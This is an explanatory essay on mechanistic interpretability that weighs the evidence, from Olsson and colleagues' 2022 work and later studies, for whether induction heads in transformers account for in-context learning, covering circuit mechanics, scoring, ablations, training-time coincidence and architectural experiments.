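# Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

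## What induction heads do and what has been claimed for them

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and its successors. When a word or word fragment repeats in the input, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described such heads in very small models.

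Three months later, much the same group made a larger claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They proposed that induction heads, or circuits that work in a similar way, might carry out most of the in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict later text better, without any change to its weights. A user relies on it when they give a model a few translated words and then a new one to translate. Researchers already know a good deal about how induction heads work, so a firm link between the two would help them understand in-context learning too. Olsson and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for investigating the link.

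### How a transformer predicts the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss at that position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 3.0 nats if it was one in twenty. The models that Olsson and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would result in a loss of about 11.1 nats per token.

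The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. A token's residual stream at any depth is its original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities.

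A standard layer consists of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately, and attention heads, which move information between tokens. A layer may have a dozen or several dozen heads. Each head works independently of the others in its layer and adds its result to the residual stream.

A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every token: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token and the key of an earlier token give a score, and the head converts these scores into attention weights that sum to one. It then uses the weights to average the tokens' values, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the residual stream of the current token. Elhage and colleagues showed that this computation separates into two circuits. The query-key circuit determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the output-value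 circuit determines how an attended token affects the prediction. Researchers can therefore freeze the query-key circuit and study the output-value circuit alone.

### The induction circuit

Olsson and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the phrase "The Dursleys" recurs. Their models split the phrase into the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". If the phrase has already appeared once and the text reaches "The Durs" again, the correct next token is "leys".

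A single attention layer cannot get there by this route. In the first layer a head's attention score depends only on the current token and the candidate token, here "urs" and "leys", and nothing in the vector for "leys" records what came before it. The best a one-layer model can do is cruder. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in such models attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, judging by general statistics of the language, and promote those. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers:

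1. At the first "leys", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and adds a record of "urs" to the residual stream of "leys". It does the same everywhere, so that every token now carries the identity of its predecessor.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token, "urs".
3. The induction head forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at the first "leys" therefore represents "urs". It matches the query, and most of the attention goes to "leys".
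4. The output-value circuit copies: whichever token the head attends to, its logit goes up. The probability of "leys" rises.

The third step works because the keys have shifted by one position, so a search for the current token lands on the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The identity of "leys" barely affects where the head attends but is crucial to what it then writes. Elhage and colleagues call feeding one head's output into the keys of another K-composition. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit that produces the same behaviour using positions instead of shifted keys. Some induction heads also match on several preceding tokens instead of one.

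When the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing. When the token has occurred earlier but is followed by something different this time, the rule gives the wrong prediction. In the same Harry Potter passage, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter", and models that have formed induction heads predict "Potter" worse there than they did earlier in training, because they predict the "D" of "Dursley" again.

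The circuit applies the same rule whatever the tokens are: if B followed A before, B becomes more likely after A now. It does not store a table of likely pairs. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested the heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, which were unlike anything in the training data, and the heads still attended to the right places.

### Scoring a head

Olsson and colleagues use that test on random tokens to define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Random tokens matter because in ordinary text a head could pick the right token merely by favouring words that tend to come next.

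Researchers usually rank heads by the first property alone. The prefix-matching score, which some papers call the induction score, is the average attention a head pays to the correct token. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write it out for a sequence of N tokens that appears twice in a row. If a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, then

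score = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] / (N−1).

The token at position N+1 repeats the first token, and the token after the first occurrence is at position 2. Each later term moves both positions forward by one. The sum stops one position before the end because no token follows the last one within the first copy.

For N = 3 and the sequence A B C A B C, only two terms remain: the attention from the second A (position 4) to the first B (position 2), and from the second B (position 5) to the first C (position 3). Three invented heads would score as follows.

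| Head | Second A to first B | Second B to first C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Head with even attention to all tokens so far | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| Previous-token head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows the score expected from a head with no preference, which falls quickly as the sequence grows. At N = 1,000, the length Bajaj and colleagues used, even attention gives a score of about 0.0007. Olsson and colleagues instead repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over ten such sequences. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) used five random sequences, each with 50 tokens repeated four times.

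The induction score is continuous, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for what counts as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues report a clear subset of heads scoring far above chance. But in four recent open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Bajaj and colleagues report average scores between 0.26 and 0.54, with most heads in each model scoring close together. Taken at face value, these scores would make nearly every head in those models an induction head to some degree, which is hard to reconcile with the clear subset Olsson and colleagues found. The top hundred heads by induction score may therefore be a sharply distinct group in one model and an arbitrary slice in another.

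An induction head is defined by copying as well as attention, and Olsson and colleagues tested copying separately. Their test measures how far a head raises the logit of the attended token compared with the other tokens in a random sample, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but below zero on copying, meaning that they attend to the right token but make it less likely. A ranking by prefix matching alone would count them as induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) calls its high-scoring heads "behavioural" induction heads and says that a true one needs verification of its mechanism. How broad the term should be is disputed.

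### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning has two common measures. One is the token-loss difference, which is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. Olsson and colleagues measured this over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and found a difference of roughly 0.4 nats in their trained models of two or more layers. This means that, on a geometric average, the models give the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Their "in-context learning score" is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so a lower score means more learning from context.

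"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that the choice of positions 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary, and reports that other positions lead to the same conclusions. The paper uses this measure because it is general, covering every way in which earlier text helps without requiring a choice of tasks. However, it does not isolate any particular ability, because it averages together the help from recurring names, consistent spelling, regular table layouts and worked examples.

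The other measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the prompt contains several worked examples of a task followed by a new question. For example, the prompt might be "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", and the correct answer would be "maison". GPT-3 made this sense of in-context learning famous, and it is what most people mean by the phrase.

Literal copying cannot produce "maison" because the word does not appear in the prompt. Other few-shot tasks require only copying. For example, Bajaj and colleagues tested models on prompts with ten lists of 14 letters, where each list is paired with a copy of itself and the model must supply the last copy. Few-shot accuracy therefore depends heavily on which tasks are used, and neither measure can be substituted for the other without justification. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025)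 reports both measures for the same head removals, a comparison that later became central to the dispute.

### Removing heads

Researchers test whether a head contributes to either measure by disabling it in a trained model and seeing how much performance drops, a method called ablation. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some collection of text. Suppose a head writes a large constant component into the residual stream whatever the input, and the later layers have adapted to it in training. Zero ablation removes the constant along with the information, so the later layers may fail for a reason unrelated to the head's function. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varied with the text. Crosbie and Shutova used mean ablation, with averages computed from 500 samples of 3,000 tokens.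 Yin and Steinhardt compared zero ablation with a third method, which replaces the head's output with that of another, randomly chosen head.

Olsson and colleagues used a more targeted version of zero ablation for their main results. They ran the model once intact and stored all its attention patterns. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing every other head to attend as it had before. This removes the information the head passes on but preserves its influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head in an induction circuit works entirely by steering the induction head's attention, so removing it this way would appear to do hardly any harm, even though the circuit cannot work without it.

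Damage to any part of a model may make it worse, so a drop in performance after ablating induction heads means little without a comparison. The usual control is to remove the same number of heads at random, but studies differ in how strict they make it. Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 1% and 3% of heads by prefix-matching score and, for the control, removed the same number of random heads from each layer. This rules out the explanation that some layers matter more than others. Bajaj and colleagues did not match layers, but they excluded the 300 highest-scoring heads from the random group. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a design that removes the top 2% of heads within every layer and compares this with removing an equal number of random heads per layer. This also balances the layers, but it removes the top 2% even from layers that have no real induction heads.

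Two other effects make ablation results harder to interpret. If two heads do similar work, removing one may change little because the other still does that work, so ablating one head at a time understates the contribution of both. The difference in loss between early and late tokens can also grow when the model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads that were not induction heads increased in-context learning by this measure. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the context. A model that loses some of that general knowledge relies more on the context, which widens the gap between early and late tokens.

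### The hypothesis of 2022

Olsson and colleagues' central claim is that induction heads "might constitute the mechanism for the actual majority" of in-context learning in large transformer models. They call the evidence preliminary and indirect. By in-context learning, they mean that a model's loss falls over the course of a text. Their evidence includes only a few examples of few-shot tasks.

The more exact version of the thesis is broader than the definition of an induction head. It covers circuits with "the same or similar" mechanism as the two-layer circuit, which complete patterns by resemblance. If something like A was followed by something like B earlier in the text, these circuits make something like B more likely after A. Olsson and colleagues give the example of translation, where a head could match each word to its counterpart in the other language and promote the equivalent of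 the word that followed the counterpart. They identify induction heads by a narrow test, literal copying of random tokens, and then try to show that the same heads also complete these looser patterns. They say that they cannot yet prove mechanistically that induction heads do this in general.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" separates two claims, that induction heads contribute *some* of in-context learning and that they contribute the *majority*. The first requires only evidence that in-context learning falls when the heads are removed. The second also requires comparing that loss with the total, and how easily this can be done depends on the architecture. In a model with attention heads and no MLPs, the logits are, up to a rescaling, a sum of one term per head and one term that depends only on the current token. The current-token term cannot reflect the context, so all in-context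 learning must come from the heads, and with attention patterns frozen, each head's contribution can be calculated almost by addition. This sum no longer holds in a model with MLPs. An MLP may combine the outputs of two heads and work nearly as well with one, or it may stop working when an ablation shifts its input, even if the missing head had no meaningful part in the computation.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run for each. Some were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and a few more had a modified attention mechanism. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, counting a head again at each saved snapshot of training. The six attention-only models have 252 heads in total, so ablating each head at 200 snapshots would already give 50,400. They grade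 their evidence as follows, with each cell based on the best argument available.

| Induction heads contribute | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| The majority of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Six arguments stand behind the grid:

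1. Early in training, every model with more than one layer goes through a short phase change, in which induction heads form and in-context learning improves sharply.
2. A change of architecture that makes induction heads easier to form brings the improvement forward, and produces it in one-layer models that otherwise never show it.
3. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduces in-context learning.
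4. Some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model pass the literal copying test and also take part in translation or match lines of text by category.
5. In small models the researchers can explain from the parameters how induction heads work and why they should help prediction, and the same mechanism could operate on more abstract representations.
6. Most measurements look alike from the smallest models to the largest, so the simplest guess is that the mechanism is the same throughout.

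Readers who cite the paper for the view that induction heads drive in-context learning usually have the bottom right cell in mind. Olsson and colleagues also grade each argument separately, and they report little evidence for that cell. They rate the fourth and sixth arguments as "plausibility" and "analogy". The fifth provides no support, because a mechanism that helps may help only a little. They rate the change of architecture as weak evidence for large models, having tried it only on models of one and two layers. They did not run the ablations on large models because of the compute required. They estimate that the compute for a full set grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so going from 13 million parameters to 13 billion multiplies it about ten thousand times. The remaining argument is the first, that two developments coincide in time during training, which they rate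 as medium evidence and describe as open to confounding.

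## Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training

The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models is mainly about timing. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of each model during training and ran the same measurements on all of them. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference starts below 0.15 nats, rises to about 0.4 over a short period of training, and then hardly changes until training ends. They place this phase change between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through a large model's training. For their small models, they also give a range of 1 to 3 billion.

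They chose the start and end of the window based on how fast the token-loss difference was changing, then checked what else happened during it. Prefix-matching scores jump as induction heads form. The training loss, which otherwise falls ever more slowly, falls faster for a while and leaves a visible bump in the curve. That curve averages over so many tokens that a new skill such as arithmetic would barely show, so the change must affect a large share of the model's predictions. One-layer models, which cannot build an induction circuit, never gain much from context by this measure and show no bump.

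The jump does not depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the phase change, loss falls over roughly the first 50 tokens of a text and then largely levels off. After the phase change, loss keeps falling past that point.

### Which predictions change

Olsson and colleagues also compared losses token by token, because an average loss cannot show whether a model has improved at everything or at one kind of prediction. They picked 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded every snapshot's loss on each token. Each snapshot's losses can be treated as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these points differ most, and plotting the first two shows a model's training as a path. Two snapshots with the same average loss can lie far apart on this plot if they do well on different tokens. The paths of models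 with two or more layers turn sharply during the phase change, which means that these models have started to improve on a different mix of tokens. The one-layer model's path has no such turn.

In the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, most of the changes in per-token loss between the start and end of the phase change fall on tokens that repeat. "Leys", the last token of "The Dursleys", becomes much easier to predict when the phrase has already appeared. The first "Mrs Potter" becomes harder to predict, because the model now predicts another "Dursley".

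The models' worse predictions of "Potter" are better evidence of copying than their improved predictions of "leys". Many kinds of learning could make "leys" more predictable, including learning more about English names. Few would make a model worse at predicting "Potter" just when its average loss is falling unusually fast, but learning to copy whatever came next last time would. Still, the example is a single paragraph that repeats a few names many times, and Olsson and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. It is good evidence that the models start copying during the phase change, but it doesn't show how much of the gain in the token-loss difference comes from copying.

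### From coincidence to cause

The argument for a causal link is that induction heads and in-context learning both appear abruptly and at the same time in model after model, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The two must therefore be connected, and the simplest explanation is that induction heads carry out the in-context learning. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference appears during the phase change, so one might attribute 75% of in-context learning to the heads.

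Olsson and colleagues call that last step naive. It depends on the assumptions that induction heads caused all of the gain that appeared in the window, and that whatever produced the gain then still produces it at the end of training. The percentage also depends on the starting level. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats would be only 63% of the total, and the share exceeds 75% only if the difference starts below 0.1 nats.

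The number of models is weaker evidence against coincidence than it seems, because the models had a lot in common. Those trained on the same dataset received the same examples in the same order. Olsson and colleagues retrained some small models on only internet books, and the phase change developed in the same way. But all the models had a context window of 8,192 tokens and, at least until about 2 billion tokens, processed roughly a million tokens per weight update.

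These two settings seem to largely determine when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied them separately and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens N at which the heads appear. If B is the number of sequences per update and C the length of each sequence in tokens, then

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

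Doubling the batch size therefore makes the heads form after about 1.5 times as many tokens, but fewer updates. Model size had no significant effect, and the formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The exact numbers may not apply to other training set-ups. For the small models in Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper, the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, well below the reported 1 to 3 billion.

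If model size hardly affects when induction heads form, models with the same batch size and context length should form them at about the same point in training, whether they have 13 million parameters or 13 billion. Any other ability whose timing depends on those settings would also appear at about the same point in all of them. Seeing induction heads and in-context learning appear together in dozens of models would then be closer to a few independent observations than to dozens.

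Olsson and colleagues checked whether a scheduled change in the training settings could have caused the phase change, and concluded that none did. In the small models, they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at about 5 billion tokens, clearly after the phase change. The learning rate is harder to rule out, because they raised it gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase change in the small models.

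### How closely the two changes coincide

The snapshots of the large models are too far apart to show whether the two changes are simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues saved only 14 or 15 for each model, at step counts that double every time. Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens, and in the models whose batch size stayed fixed, the next two snapshots come at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. In-context learning could improve a billion tokens before or after the induction heads form, and both changes might still show up between the same two snapshots. Olsson and colleagues list this among their reasons for caution. This problem does not apply to the small models, for which they saved 200 snapshots, about one every 50 million tokens.

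Few publicly available models have checkpoints early enough to study this. The first checkpoint of OLMo, a family of open models, comes after 4 billion tokens, when the phase change has probably passed. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models and saved 30 checkpoints of each within the first billion tokens. Prefix-matching scores rose first, and accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence rose slightly later.

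One would expect this order if the heads produce the ability, but the lag may come from the accuracy measure, which still counts a prediction as wrong when the correct token moves from last place in the model's ranking to second. When Aoyama and colleagues used the token's average rank instead, it changed at about the same time as the heads' scores. They measured only literal copying, so their finer timing does not extend to in-context learning in general. They leave open whether models that form induction heads earlier end up learning differently from context.

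### A possible shared cause

Even if induction heads and in-context learning appeared at exactly the same time, a third development could have caused both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to compose its layers, so that heads in later layers start to use the output of earlier heads. This would make induction circuits possible, along with any other mechanism that needs several heads to work together, and many of those mechanisms could contribute to in-context learning. One-layer models cannot help decide between the two explanations, because their attention heads cannot compose.

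For large models, Olsson and colleagues consider the most compelling alternative to be that other kinds of composition between heads form during the same phase change as induction heads and also contribute to in-context learning. A larger model has more heads, so it has capacity for kinds of composition that a small one does not. If these also form during the phase change, above some model size they could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

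Researchers can exclude such rivals in toy models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a simplified transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, on lists of item-label pairs followed by one of the items again. The model had to supply that item's label. Under some idealised assumptions they proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and they found that three of these account for the result:

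1. One makes each label attend to the item before it.
2. One makes the repeated item attend to the label that carries a match.
3. One outputs that label.

Together the three make up an induction circuit, and the loss drops as they grow. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the loss still dropped, slightly earlier. So forming an induction circuit can by itself make the loss fall abruptly.

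In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) also intervened during training on synthetic data. They held chosen activations fixed throughout a run to see what the rest of the network could still learn, and identified three subcircuits whose interaction drives the formation of induction heads and produces the phase change. They describe the shared timing in natural text only as an "interesting coincidence". That caution seems right to me for the toy results too. Ordinary text rewards many uses of context, but Muşat and colleagues' task consists entirely of looking up what followed an earlier item, so a lookup circuit was bound to account for all of the improvement.

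### A constant score in a changing model

The token-loss difference stays near 0.4 nats after the phase change, but this doesn't show that in-context learning is complete or that its mechanism is settled. The measure is a gap between two losses, and both keep falling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is 3.4 nats at the 50th token and 3.0 at the 500th just after the phase change, and 2.6 and 2.2 at the end of training. The gap is the same, but the finished model already predicts the easier tokens well at position 50, so the remaining 0.4 nats must come from harder ones. Additional mechanisms may have formed to predict them.

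Olsson and colleagues raise this problem themselves, concluding that the case for induction heads is more solid at the time of the phase change than at the end of training. They also find it puzzling that the growing ability to use context balances the growing difficulty of what remains so exactly. The balance holds across model sizes too, with a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters having nearly the same score. A measure that barely separates those two models could easily miss a change of mechanism within one of them.

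A later experiment found that a model's copying can improve sharply long after its token-loss difference has levelled off. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test prompt contained 50 different sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. An answer counted as correct if the model reproduced that sequence's last six tokens. The token-loss difference levelled off at 0.5 nats after about 1.85 billion training tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and rose sharply at around 15 billion.

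The strictness of the test probably explains some of that delay. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently, would complete all six in under 2% of cases, while one that is right 90% of the time would manage about 53%. Steady progress on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden late improvement. But this progress in the skill that defines induction heads took place long after the token-loss difference had stopped rising. In the one model whose heads they tracked, Lv and colleagues also found that induction heads formed in the shallow layers before the deeper ones. They did not test few-shot tasks, because they lacked the computing resources to train a model that could do them reliably.

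### Few-shot accuracy over training

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tracked few-shot accuracy at eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models, a family of open models with public training histories. They report that induction heads emerge near step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and that few-shot accuracy starts to rise at around the same time. The average score of the top 2% of induction heads then climbs steeply and levels off or declines slightly, while accuracy keeps rising gradually until the end of training.

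The shared start fits the 2022 hypothesis and extends it to the more familiar measure of in-context learning, although eight checkpoints can establish the timing only roughly. The later rise is harder to attribute to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produce the first gains and that function vector heads, whose output represents the task shown in the examples, produce the later ones. Function vector heads appear near step 16,000, and some of them scored highly as induction heads earlier in training.

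Induction heads may keep contributing more to in-context learning even after their score levels off. The score measures attention on random tokens, so it could stay flat while the same heads become more useful on real text, for example because earlier layers supply them with better representations. But the Pythia curves do rule out the idea that few-shot ability arrives in full when the induction heads form.

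The abruptness may also depend on what one measures. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a model saved every 200 steps over 40,000 steps of training. Different levels of in-context learning emerged gradually, and the model's use of longer contexts improved from the start.

These results on natural text are all correlations, observed without changing whether induction heads form. Removing the heads from a finished model can show that the model needs them at that checkpoint, but not that their formation caused in-context learning to develop, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Testing that causal claim requires altering training. One way is to change the architecture, as Olsson and colleagues also did. The other is to stop rewarding the model for predictions that induction could make, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*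 (2025) did.

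## Changing the architecture so that induction heads form earlier or are needed less

The token-loss difference rises sharply only in transformers with at least two layers, the minimum for an induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues call this "pretty weak evidence" because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction, and checked whether the rise appeared.

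### Smeared keys

An induction head's keys must carry information about each token's predecessor, which a previous-token head in an earlier layer normally supplies. In the "smeared key" models, every head instead mixes each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key(j) = s × k(j) + (1 − s) × k(j−1), with s = σ(α).

Here k(j) is the key that the head would normally compute at position j, and α is a number learned in training, separately for each head. The logistic function σ turns α into a weight s between 0 and 1. The head is ordinary when s = 1, and its keys are shifted by one position, as in an induction circuit, when s = 0.

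Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so a smeared head's score for an earlier token is a weighted sum of how well the current token matches that token and how well it matches that token's predecessor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head scores identical tokens 10 and different ones 0, and that s, the weight on the first match, is 0.2. When the text reaches "The Durs" for the second time, the first "leys" scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, because its predecessor is "urs". The first "urs" scores only 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so "leys" gets about 400 times as much attention weight. Smearing doesn't change the values, so the head copies "leys".

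If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper ones might go through it earlier. If induction is only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement in deeper models should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, each with a standard model for comparison. The token-loss difference rose in the one-layer smeared-key model but never in its standard counterpart. In the two-layer smeared-key model, it rose earlier than in the standard one. They report that in-context learning changed along with induction heads.

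This is better evidence than the shared timing in ordinary models. Batch size and context length largely determine when the phase change happens, but they were the same in each pair, so they cannot explain the shift. The rise also appears in the one-layer model, which counts against the idea that it requires some more general ability to combine heads across layers.

Olsson and colleagues still conclude only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning. An experiment on one- and two-layer models cannot rule out other mechanisms in larger models or a change of mechanism later in training. They rate the evidence as medium for small models and weaker for large ones, partly because the modification makes a bigger difference in small models. A deep transformer can spare a few heads to track previous tokens, so it gains less from smeared keys. The experiment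 also measured in-context learning only by the token-loss difference, so it does not show whether the one-layer model became better at few-shot tasks.

### Other lookups that smeared keys allow

Smeared keys also let a head do more than induction, which looks for an earlier token whose predecessor is the same as the current token. A head can learn to look for any relation between the current token and an earlier token's predecessor. For example, at "Mr", a head could attend to whatever followed "Mrs" and promote "Dursley". At "said", it could attend to words that followed "Mr" or "Mrs" and promote surnames in general. Both behaviors would help a model predict later text better than earlier text.

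Whether this weakens the inference depends on how broadly one defines induction. The broad version of the hypothesis includes completing patterns by resemblance, which covers the lookup from "Mr" to "Mrs" but not the one from "said" to "Mr", because those words do not resemble each other. The experiment therefore supports the claim that lookups based on the preceding token can produce the rise, but it does not show how much of the rise comes from induction. Training a smeared-key model and then removing the heads that pass the random-token test would help separate induction's contribution from that of other lookups.

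Ordinary transformers have the same ambiguity, because every later head can use a previous-token head's output, either for induction or for any other lookup of this kind.

### Hard-wired n-gram heads

A stricter modification is to fix the attention pattern so that a head can find only exact matches. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with "n-gram heads". A head of order n attends equally to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last n tokens in the same sequence. At order 1, this is the attention pattern of an ideal induction head. The model learns only how to use the tokens that the head finds.

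They added these heads to RetNet and GLA, two architectures that replace standard attention with a running summary of fixed size. They tested the models on a synthetic task in which each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from a randomly generated automaton, a small machine with 4 to 12 states that determines which symbols may follow which. The model had to work out the rules from the strings, and the test automata were not in the training data. Accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction was a symbol the automaton allowed.

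| Model | No added heads | Order 1 | Orders 1 and 2 | Orders 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 80.0% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| GLA | 52.6% | 81.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Standard transformer | 92.6% | – | – | – |

With heads of orders 1 and 2, GLA and RetNet both roughly matched the transformer. Literal induction on one token produced most of the gain in GLA but did little for RetNet, which needed matches on two tokens. Transformers learn such heads on their own. In an eight-layer transformer, Akyürek and colleagues found two heads that attend to the previous token and a later head that attends to whatever followed the last two tokens when they appeared earlier.

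This is good evidence that RetNet and GLA lacked exact matching, and that this explains most of their deficit on this task. But the method suits strings from small automata unusually well, because counting what followed the last two or three symbols predicts them fairly well, which isn't true of few-shot translation.

The effects were smaller on natural text. Akyürek and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, with n-gram layers in place of two ordinary ones. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, not few-shot accuracy. The standard transformer improved the most. Its perplexity fell from 16.96 to 15.82, which lowers the loss by about 0.07 nats per token. A standard transformer can form induction heads on its own, so at this size and amount of training, those heads evidently did not already provide all the benefit of the n-gram layers.

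GLA's perplexity fell from 15.65 to 15.24 with heads of all three orders, but only to 15.54 with heads of order 1, a gain of about 0.007 nats. If GLA had no other way to do induction, and induction accounted for most of the token-loss difference of 0.4 nats, the gain from order-1 heads should have been much larger. GLA probably already gets much of the same benefit from its running summary. The comparison between 0.007 and 0.4 nats is rough, because the two figures measure different things and the new heads replaced useful layers.

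### Copying at the output

About 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training dataset, have already appeared in the preceding text of up to 4,000 tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave transformers a separate way to predict such tokens. An ordinary model computes its prediction from the last layer's output by scoring every entry in the vocabulary. Theirs also scores every position in the context, using queries and keys as an attention head does, and turns the scores into probabilities. Each token's copy probability is the sum over the positions where it stands. The final prediction mixes the two:

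p(token) = (1 − λ) × p_vocabulary(token) + λ × p_copy(token).

The model computes λ at each position, based on whether it should copy and whether the context contains anything suitable to copy. Training adds no special reward for copying, so the model learns when to copy through the usual next-token loss.

Godey and Artzi counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was above 0.3 on a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. Of the 768 heads in their 1.7-billion-parameter models, 13 to 15 met this threshold in the ordinary models and 4 in the copy-paste models. The copy-paste models still copied better, and those with at least some full-attention layers predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. The ordinary models got worse as the sequence grew. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats, compared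 with 10.8 for a uniform guess.

So a transformer can copy well with very few induction heads if another component does the copying, but that component works much like an induction head. To find "leys" after "urs", it needs a key at "leys" that reflects the preceding "urs", and the ordinary layers still have to supply that information. The copy-paste models therefore still use induction, but most of it now happens at the output.

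Godey and Artzi measured few-shot performance on three tasks from LongBench, a set of tests with long inputs. The model classifies questions in TREC, answers questions in TriviaQA, and summarises conversations in SAMSum. The scores below were measured before any fine-tuning, and list the ordinary model first and the copy-paste model second.

| Attention in the ordinary layers | TREC | TriviaQA | SAMSum |
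|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 39.0 → 55.0 | 20.8 → 26.0 | 2.2 → 4.0 |
| Some layers full, others limited to 256 tokens | 36.0 → 60.5 | 25.2 → 27.7 | 0.2 → 17.2 |
| All layers limited to 256 tokens | 25.5 → 54.5 | 24.0 → 22.0 | 0.3 → 14.5 |

The largest gains are on TREC, where the model can copy the correct label from the examples in the prompt. This fits the idea that better copying helps with few-shot tasks whose answers are in the context. However, the prompts were up to 16,000 tokens long, while the models had trained on sequences of 4,096. Ordinary models predict text poorly at such lengths, so some of the gain may come from handling long inputs better rather than from learning more from the examples. After fine-tuning, the advantage was less consistent, and on TREC the copy-paste model with full attention scored 8.0, compared with 15.5 for the ordinary model.

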